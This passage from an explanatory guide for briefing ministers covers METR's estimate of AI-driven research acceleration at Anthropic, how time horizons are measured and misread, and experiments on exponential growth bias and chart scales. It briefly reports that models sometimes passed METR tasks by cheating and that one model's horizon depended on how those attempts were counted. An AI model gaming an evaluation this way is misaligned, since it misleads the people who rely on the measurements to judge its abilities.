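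Item response theory partly solves this problem by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark, which allows for tests that are more sensitive to small improvements. But it can only distinguish a better model from a more sensitive test by assuming that all the tests follow the same kind of curve. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which he considers consistent with his explanation but far from conclusive.

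The objection also applies to METR's estimate, but outsiders can't tell how strongly, because Anthropic hasn't published enough about its internal benchmarks to show whether the mix changed around October 2025. METR notes that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with scores close to the maximum. If so, fewer and fewer tests still separate the newest models, and the value of a point at the top of the scale depends heavily on those few.

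#### Evidence from other measures

The 2024 acceleration is more credible if measures with different weaknesses also show it, and they mostly do. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI tested: ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built only from mathematics tests. The time horizon sped up by 40%, though, compared with 90% for ECI. Lewis adds that METR's tasks also came from separate collections, one of short tasks and one of longer ones, and that the speed-up appears at about the point where models moved from the first to the second. ECI and the time horizon therefore share a fault and can't confirm each other.

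There is less independent evidence for Anthropic's more recent acceleration. In another LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that the acceleration also appears in the ordinary ECI, so it is not a product of Anthropic's private benchmarks. He suggests a different explanation from METR's. OpenAI's models sped up by a factor of about two in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI. This would fit the lower ratio of 1.4 when other developers are included.

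Time horizons provide a rough check. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for tasks that models complete half the time, but within the margin of error. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 5 points per doubling, Anthropic's old pace of 15.5 points a year equals a doubling every 3.9 months, and its new pace of 28.8 points equals one every 2.1 months. The measured 3.6 months is much closer to the old pace.

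The best public check on the doubling therefore doesn't yet confirm it, but it doesn't refute METR either. The exchange rate is approximate, and Anthropic's points may not be worth the same as Epoch AI's. The 3.6 months also comes only from public models, while METR's ratio includes models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

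METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redacted material. METR may therefore have stronger support for its conclusion than the 1.9 alone, but outside readers can't check this.

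#### Why the wording matters

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at exactly this point. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

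In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The measurement can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's wording was misleading, though true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

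Errors in the ratio also grow when people use it in further calculations. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the discovery of better algorithms by two to three times, because the growth in computing power has not accelerated. If researchers' time and computing power matter about equally for discovery, AI must have boosted researchers' work by the square of that, or four to nine times. After a final adjustment, she arrives at about ten. Starting from 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a boost of only two to three times before that adjustment.

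A briefing on METR's finding could read:

> METR, an outside group, estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's AI models have gained points on a combined index of well-defined tests about 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Both figures assume that a point means the same amount of progress at every level of the index. METR saw further evidence, but Anthropic did not allow METR to publish most of it.

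## Report a time horizon

Time horizons are measured in hours, so they need less explanation than points on an index. This helps explain why METR's time-horizon chart has become so famous. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that the best model succeeds about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person 27 hours.

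People often misread the number, though it looks self-explanatory. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that an MIT Technology Review article called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx of METR told the same magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests each model on a fixed set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check its result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

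1. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.
2. Give each task one length. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.
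3. Run the model on every task several times, usually six to eight. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating.
4. Plot the success rates against the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of task length takes up the same space on the chart. Then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% for short tasks towards 0% for long ones.
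5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the time horizon.

The curve in step 4 comes down to a short formula, which METR gives in a slightly different form in a technical note from March 2026:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the curve predicted 80% success on tasks of a little over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The formula then gives these chances:

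| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours. The model fails nearly one in five of the one-hour tasks and still completes 40% of those that take a person 24 hours, so a briefing would be wrong to describe 12 hours as the longest task the model can do.

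### Why one model can have several horizons

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with about 170 tasks. By the end of that year, the newest models could do many of the longest tasks, so the set no longer measured them well. METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January 2026 with 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

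Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has three published horizons, although the model itself never changed.

| METR's analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Version 1.1, corrected | 4 hours 53 minutes | |

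The estimates for older models changed more. In the January update, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would give a 25-fold gain, but the gain is 16-fold if both figures come from the first version and 59-fold if both come from version 1.1.

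Even version 1.1 soon became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

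The 27-hour figure comes from the November update, which added much longer tasks. It should not go on the same line as the earlier figures without a note, even though it happens to fit one old forecast. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a month later, she decided that her guess was much too low. The best public model in November was only slightly above 24 hours, though on different tasks.

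METR also tested models on work with no clear right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a second MIT Technology Review article. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, as METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". But the 27 hours covers only tasks with checkable answers, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks without them will remain hard to establish.

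### What 27 hours does not mean

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's original paper, listed the common mistakes in a note that METR published in January 2026.

The horizon measures the amount of human work in a task, though many people take it to be the time that an AI can work on its own. An AI is typically several times faster than a person when it succeeds. If a model worked five times as fast, it would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. Equally, running all weekend doesn't prove that an AI has a long horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task, in METR's sense, is something like fixing a complicated system where each repair reveals the next fault.

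Other summaries obscure or omit the success rate. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* defines the horizon as the length of task a model can "reliably complete", then gives a success rate of 50% in the next sentence. Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* opens with tasks that take an expert "about a full working week" and gives no success rate. If that claim refers to the 27 hours, it also overstates the horizon, because 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days.

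Kwa notes that some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR does not publish horizons at such high rates. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than METR had in total. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the result, because if they capped every model's score at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

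Trying again does not always help either. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official who gets a bad answer should therefore not assume that the next attempt has a 50% chance of success.

Horizons also don't carry over from software to other work. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. That figure was the doubling time for the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the model has to look at a screen and operate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a software horizon of about two hours, and Kwa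 puts its horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If the same ratios still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of visual computer use. The ratios may well have changed since January, but a minister thinking about clerical work should ask for a measurement of clerical work.

Even in software, "12 hours of human work" may be much less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's time. METR regards its two-hour tasks as ones that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would be quicker.

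Chief executives have changed their strategies because of the chart, according to The Star, but the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace. Kwa explains why doubling the horizon does not double the automation. Suppose an engineer has to correct the AI ten times during a project, for ten minutes each time. A model with twice the horizon might need only five corrections, but its mistakes will probably be more complicated, so each correction might take 15 minutes. The engineer's time then falls by a quarter, from 100 minutes to 75. To work out the real saving, researchers would need records of how people divide their time between writing instructions, waiting and checking.

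### The trend is firmer than any single horizon

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyses one weak point, the figures for how long each task takes a human. METR treats these times as exact, although each may rest on one person's attempt or on an estimate. The reanalysis carries this uncertainty through to the final results.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. METR leaves out people's failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the November result of 27 hours, the horizon could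 be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

An error of that kind would not change the trend. If the people METR timed were all 2.3 times slower than typical professionals, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long. Horizons of one, two and four hours should then be 26, 52 and 104 minutes, and each is still double the one before. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. Kwa reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who points out that most of the longer tasks have no human times.

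The figure of 10% also leaves out the choice of tasks, which matters more. When METR moved to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is a change of about 20%. Even so, both versions show horizons doubling two or three times a year. A briefing can state this with some confidence. (The next section covers how to convey such a pace.)

For a single horizon, reasonable choices of method make a large difference. Taking the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR's own checks in its March note, the alternatives look like this:

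| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has never made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Fit a different but reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Cap the length of every task at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible |

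In the second row, the model's 50% horizon gets shorter even though it does better on the short tasks. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length, but the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

Nearly all of these changes lower the estimate, while counting people's failed attempts raises it. The largest possible correction for noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to about 4.8 hours, below its published range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The other changes all leave it inside that range, mostly because the range is so wide. With this much uncertainty, it makes little sense to report that one new model is 10% ahead of another.

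### Does a doubled horizon mean doubled ability?

Lewis argues that counting in minutes distorts the picture of progress, although "twice as long" is correct as a statement about tasks. A model's horizon is close to an exponential function of its plain score on METR's tasks, and each gain of about six percentage points doubles it. Going from one minute to two therefore takes about the same gain in score as going from five hours to ten, even though the second increase is 300 times as large in minutes.

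The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months. Counted in minutes, that step is larger than all earlier progress combined. Counted in points, it is worth about eight, which is a respectable gain but not a revolutionary one.

Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress, at least in the lower part of METR's chart. Many people read the chart by counting doublings, since its vertical axis usually gives each doubling the same height. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this reading on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting a task's difficulty depend on its length in a more flexible way. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than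 a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

The choice of a fixed 50% is also a convention. People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. On that definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. The new measure probably grows so fast because it marks the point where the success rates of the model and the people cross, and both rates fall as tasks get longer. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. Neither definition is wrong, but a minister who heard only the faster figure would expect a much longer horizon next year than one who heard only the usual figure.

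*How to game the METR plot* argues, more radically, that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. That seems too strong. When METR tried other curves on Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5, which can't explain why horizons have grown more than 10,000-fold since GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds at most. The post is more convincing when it points out that developers are trying hard to improve on the type of task METR uses. Kwa concedes that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade, which makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating how models will do in real work.

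The past trend also isn't enough to predict future progress. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Is it still the best number to give a minister?

METR's Cotra makes a good case that the time horizon is the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. A minister learns almost nothing from hearing that a model gained eight points on METR's tasks, but "software jobs that take a skilled person about 12 hours" describes the work and gives a rough idea of its cost. The measure also allows comparisons over several years, during which most benchmarks have become useless because models score close to the maximum.

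Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and unrealistic, and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of the researchers' own peers. It credits METR with being open about the problem with the tasks.

The objection to the sample is fair when applied to the hours. Most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. But an unusual group of people shifts all the horizons together, and the reanalysis suggests that this barely changes the trend.

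The objection to the tasks is harder to answer, because it affects how well the hours reflect real work. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch index with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from converting scores to horizons. But OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

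*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can measure difficulty in general. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a hostile leader to end a war are all difficult, but they probably can't be compared in hours. The post says the horizon may still track progress towards particular abilities. In a briefing, it therefore seems right to present the horizon only as the size of software job that a model has an even chance of completing, with no claim about intelligence or other professions.

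### A sentence that keeps its conditions

A good summary of a time horizon gives the success rate, the field and the range, and explains what the hours mean. It also helps to say that the hours are for a person new to the project, because officials will otherwise think of their own experienced staff. If the summary compares the model with an earlier one, both figures should come from the same version of the tasks.

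The November figure of 27 hours can go into the same form once the writer has added the range from METR's update. For Claude Opus 4.6, the complete sentence is:

> In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person new to the project about 12 hours (plausible range 5 to 66 hours). The hours measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone, and they do not apply to other kinds of work.

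## Describe the speed of progress in words and charts

A time horizon of 27 hours describes how good models were in November 2026. Officials also want to know how fast that figure is rising, and the usual answer is a doubling time, which Kinniment and colleagues put at about 3.6 months. To estimate next year's time horizon, a reader has to double the current one several times, and experiments show that people are bad at guessing the result.

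### People underestimate compounding

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so each increase is larger than the one before. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to greatly underestimate where such growth will end up. In an old story, a ruler agrees to pay the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third and so on. He doesn't realize until too late that the total is more rice than the whole world harvests.

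Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether the way growth is worded changes how far off people's estimates are. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth because of Covid-19, they recruited 227 students, nearly all from Swiss universities. They excluded students of subjects like mathematics and physics, and the most common fields were law, medicine and architecture. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many people would be infected after 30 days.

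The researchers told 116 of the students the daily growth rate and the other 111 the doubling time. Both groups had the same information, because something that grows by 26% a day doubles every three days.

| Question | True answer | Median guess, and share who guessed too low, given the growth rate | The same, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
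| Fast spread: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | About 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast spread to the slow one | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |

In the fast case, people given the growth rate made a median guess of 15,000, about 65 times too low. Adding the same 26% of 974 each day for thirty days, with no compounding, gives about 8,600, which is much closer to their guess than the right answer is. The doubling time is easier to work with because people can count the doublings. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and the median guess of 256,000 was roughly what eight would give, or about a quarter of the right answer.

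Most of the students knew about the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had done on the fast question, 83% of one group and 91% of the other said that most people had guessed too low. Writing "remember that this growth is exponential" in a briefing is therefore unlikely to help much. The writer has to do the multiplication and print the result. Schonger and Sele similarly suggest that policymakers consider requiring lenders to disclose the final amount due.

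For the third question, the closest to a policy decision, students estimated how many infections a country would avoid by adopting hand-washing and social distancing. Both groups did worse on it than on the plain growth questions. Some students gave exactly the difference between their two earlier estimates. Of the rest, 75% of those given growth rates and 66% of those given doubling times gave a number smaller than that difference. So people who underestimate growth underestimate the effect of changing it even more.

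The participants were young students guessing about a disease, whereas ministers have staff who can do the calculations, so errors in government may not be the same size. But the conditions favoured accurate guesses, because the participants were educated and had been hearing about exponential growth for weeks.

### Convert the doubling time for the reader

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, and a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 2^3.33, or about 10.

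| Doubling time | Growth per month | Multiple after one year | Multiple after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 9% | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 10% | 3.3 | 11 |
| 5 months | 15% | 5.3 | 28 |
| 4 months | 19% | 8 | 64 |
| 3.6 months | 21% | 10 | 102 |

Readers can estimate a doubling time without a calculator by dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period. A quantity that grows by 9% a month doubles in about eight months. Schonger and Sele recommend this "rule of 72" to anyone who is given a growth rate.

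The table also shows why a change of pace is easy to misjudge. The British ministers wrote in their open letter of April 2026 that the doubling time had fallen from eight months to four. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly multiple, from 2.8 to 8, because twice as many doublings fit into the year. Many readers would take "twice as fast" to mean that the multiple only doubles, to 5.7.

The same applies to any proposal that would slow progress down. If a measure lengthened the doubling time of METR's horizon from 3.6 months to seven, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 290 hours in two years instead of 2,700. A briefing on such a measure should print both end values, because "progress would be half as fast", though true, gives officials almost no idea of that difference.

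Each of these multiples describes only the quantity measured. "AI improves tenfold every year" is wrong because it leaves that quantity out, as Coast FM did. "The length of software task that models complete half the time is growing about tenfold a year" is longer but includes it. By Lewis's figure of about six percentage points per doubling, a tenfold rise in METR's horizon is also a rise of about 20 points in the plain score. Both describe the same models on the same tests, and neither measures AI in general.

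### Linear or logarithmic charts

On a linear chart, equal distances up the side stand for equal amounts, such as 10, 20 and 30 hours. On a logarithmic chart, they stand for equal multiples, such as 1, 10 and 100 hours. Exponential growth looks like a curve that shoots upwards on a linear chart and like a straight line on a logarithmic one. Charts of METR's time horizon usually use a logarithmic scale, which makes a change of pace easy to see. However, the point halfway between 1 hour and 16 hours on such a chart is 4 hours, and a reader used to linear charts will guess about 8.

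Covid-19 led to a series of experiments on the choice, and at first sight they contradict each other.

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), 2,074 people in the United States saw either a linear or a logarithmic chart of the country's Covid-19 deaths and were asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. The regression results imply that 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. With a chart of an invented infection, which nobody could have known about from the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. Random guessing would do better than 10%, so most of the logarithmic group were probably comparing heights on the page.

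Participants also predicted the total number of deaths a week ahead. The total was 39,014 when the experiment began, and the researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it fell between about 49,200 and 62,600, the range from a standard forecasting model. The actual figure was 54,256. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group predicted accurately. The logarithmic group guessed higher, and nearly two thirds of its predictions fell outside even a wider range that the researchers considered reasonable.

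Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, divided 2,500 people in Canada into three groups and showed one a linear chart of cases, one a logarithmic chart and one no chart. They asked people how strongly they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected nearly everyone to be back at work. The answers were practically the same in all three groups. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians may already have made up their minds, or may have seen so many charts of both kinds that one more made no difference. Support also had little room to rise, since 54% of people rated theirs 10 out of 10. The researchers warn against assuming that the result holds everywhere.

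Romano and colleagues did report effects on policy views. For example, people who saw the linear chart wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer, though they were less keen on closing them in the first place. But these effects appear only after adjusting for many other answers, including whether the person had understood the chart. The type of chart had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create differences that aren't real. Without the adjustment, the scale made no clear difference to any of the policy questions. The American and Canadian experiments therefore agree better than their titles suggest. The scale strongly affects what people understand, but there is no good evidence that a single chart changes what they want the government to do.

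Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues reported a directly conflicting result in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), finding that people extrapolate better from logarithmic charts. Their 122 volunteers each saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The right answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Some charts were linear and some logarithmic, and the vertical axis went up to either 1,000 or 10,000.

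Nearly all the guesses were too low. For the slowest outbreaks, guesses were closer on logarithmic charts, and for the very slowest they were almost exactly right. For faster outbreaks, the linear chart with an axis up to 10,000 was clearly worse than the other three versions. Its line had barely left the bottom of the page by day 20. A linear chart with an axis that fitted the data did about as well as a logarithmic one. The height of the axis made no difference on logarithmic charts.

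Hutzler and colleagues also explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, while most people who see a logarithmic chart in a newspaper get no explanation.

#### Why the results differ

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the experiments disagreed because they used different tasks. They showed 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science, a chart of invented daily cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. The students answered three questions about what the chart showed and two about what would happen next.

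Between 86% and 95% of the students answered the descriptive questions correctly with the linear chart, and between 42% and 54% with the logarithmic one. But when asked whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's large outbreak or Finland's small one, 96% were right with the logarithmic chart and only 60% with the linear one. When asked to estimate the number of Czech cases on day 10, the students guessed too low from the linear chart and too high from the logarithmic one.

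Most of the disagreement arises because people read amounts better from a linear chart but recognise the course of growth better from a logarithmic one. People find it hard to turn a logarithmic chart into a number, and those in both Vilnius and the United States overestimated. Logarithmic charts are therefore risky when the reader is meant to come away with a forecast.

A short explanation helps, but it helps some readers more than others. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed the students two slides about the chart they had seen, with extra labels and gridlines, and asked the questions again. Among students with the linear chart, correct answers about the Czech outbreak rose from 61% to 93%. Among those with the logarithmic chart, the share of computer scientists who read off a value correctly rose from 35% to 89%, while the share of language students rose only from 50% to 58%. Before the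 explanation, the computer scientists had done no better than the others, though they were more confident.

#### A chart for a briefing

For a minister who will look at a chart once, the safest choice is a linear chart that fits the data, with the value printed beside each point. It shows how much has changed without requiring the reader to interpret the axis. Its weakness is that early growth is hard to see. If the horizons run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, the first four points sit in the bottom quarter of the chart, so progress seems negligible at first and then very sudden. Stating in the title that the figure doubled at every step can correct this impression.

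The projected value is better placed in the text or a two-line table than on that chart. If the axis has to reach 270 hours, the present 27 hours will be a tenth of the way up, and everything before it will look flat. The flat-looking version misled Hutzler and colleagues' volunteers most.

A logarithmic chart is the better choice when the point is that the pace has or hasn't changed, or when two series of very different sizes have to appear together. It then needs labels in familiar units at every gridline, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, and a caption like this one:

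> Each gridline on this chart marks a task length four times that of the gridline below it, so a straight trend line means that task length keeps multiplying at the same pace. A task halfway between two gridlines is twice as long as one on the lower gridline.

Most briefings don't need a logarithmic scale for percentage scores. The scores can't go above 100%, and a linear chart from 0 to 100 shows how much room is left.

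### How forecasts of AI have done

The bias in these experiments suggests that people would also underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

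Some of the forecasts were his own. He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April |
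| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | May prove too high |

The gap between 32% and 94% exaggerates how far off Todd's forecast was, because scores jumped after Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026. But models had already beaten the forecast on the old version, a year early.

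Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that if a low score is doubling at regular intervals, a model at 10% should next reach 20%, not 12%. (This can hold only while scores are low, since a score of 60% can't double.) He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved.

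### Should a briefing extend the trend line?

Todd's results are a good argument for projecting the most recent trend forward. Careful forecasters who expected progress to fall back towards its old pace forecast too little, and simply extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than most of their forecasts. Leaving out a projection doesn't avoid the problem, because readers will make their own, and the answers from Schonger and Sele's students suggest that these are likely to be too low.

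The long list of misses is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasts cover one period, in which progress happened to continue at the faster pace, and they aren't independent, because the same few models produced the results in mathematics, programming and long software tasks. If progress had slowed in 2025, most of these forecasts would have been too high. A writer therefore shouldn't raise a trend just because forecasts are usually too low, since forecasters may have adjusted by now, as Todd did.

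Extending a trend also means choosing which one, and the choice of starting date matters more than how the line is drawn. In January, METR calculated a doubling time of about 196 days from all its data and about 131 days from models released since 2023. Over a year, the 196-day doubling time gives growth of 3.6 times and the 131-day one gives 6.9 times, while the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November gives 10 times.

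A trend in one quantity may also be a poor guide to another. Naam reports that the length of tasks models handle in real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A minister who had used the benchmark trends to predict changes in the labour market would have been badly wrong.

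The most important events may not appear on any chart. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. FrontierMath scores were rising fast, but he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

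#### How quickly the assumptions take over

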